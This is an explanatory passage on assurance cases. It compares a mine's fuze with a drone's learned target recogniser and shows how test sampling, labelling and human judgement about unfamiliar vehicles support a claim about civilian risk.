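An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It starts with a claim about the system and the conditions of use, then divides that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Britain has required operators of offshore oil platforms to write safety cases since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988.

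The format works for both kinds of system because it allows different kinds of evidence. For an anti-vehicle mine, the main claim might be that it will not harm civilians on a particular road this month. Load tests support the claim that it fires only above 150 kg, while the claim that no civilian vehicle will reach it relies on judgement about a fence and patrols.

For a drone with a learned recogniser, suppose the main claim is that the risk to civilian vehicles is acceptable if the drone searches a mapped area for tanks for two hours. A simplified case might look like this:

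| Smaller claim | Evidence | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The drone uses the weights that testers approved and can't attack outside the mapped area | A check of the weights file, traced flight software and tests at the boundary | Inspection and testing |
| The recogniser wrongly accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles like those in the test | No errors in 3,000 independent encounters | Sampling, with 95% confidence |
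| The test labels are correct | A second group of experts labels the vehicles again | Agreement between people |
| Civilian vehicles in this area will be like those in the test | Recent footage, weather reports and a survey of local traffic | **Judgement** |
| The remaining risk is acceptable for this attack | An estimate of civilian traffic and of the attack's military value | Legal and military judgement |

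The fourth claim connects the test results to the real attack, and no calculation can establish it. Footage can show that the area has more tractors than the test set, but people have to decide whether tractors are different enough to matter. A rule that keeps the drone inside the mapped area doesn't help, because the unfamiliar vehicles may be inside it. Nobody has to make this judgement about the mine's fuze, because it responds only to force.

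The last claim needs judgement for any weapon, but calculations can inform that judgement. If commanders expect 200 civilian vehicles in two hours, an error rate just under 1 in 1,000 would give up to an 18% chance of at least one wrong match. If they shorten the search to 12 minutes and so expect only 20 vehicles, the chance falls to about 2%. Both figures depend on the fourth claim, so they could be far too low if the vehicles differ from those in the test.

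A well-organised safety case can still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. Developers could make the same mistake by assuming that a recogniser with an excellent test score is safe.

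They can reduce this risk by writing down in advance what would make the fourth claim false, and by assigning someone outside the project to look for it. For the drone, the list might include snow, a replacement camera, a harvest that brings tractors onto the roads, and families fleeing in trucks covered with tarpaulins. If any of these appeared, commanders would have to stop relying on the approval until testers had collected and labelled new pictures.
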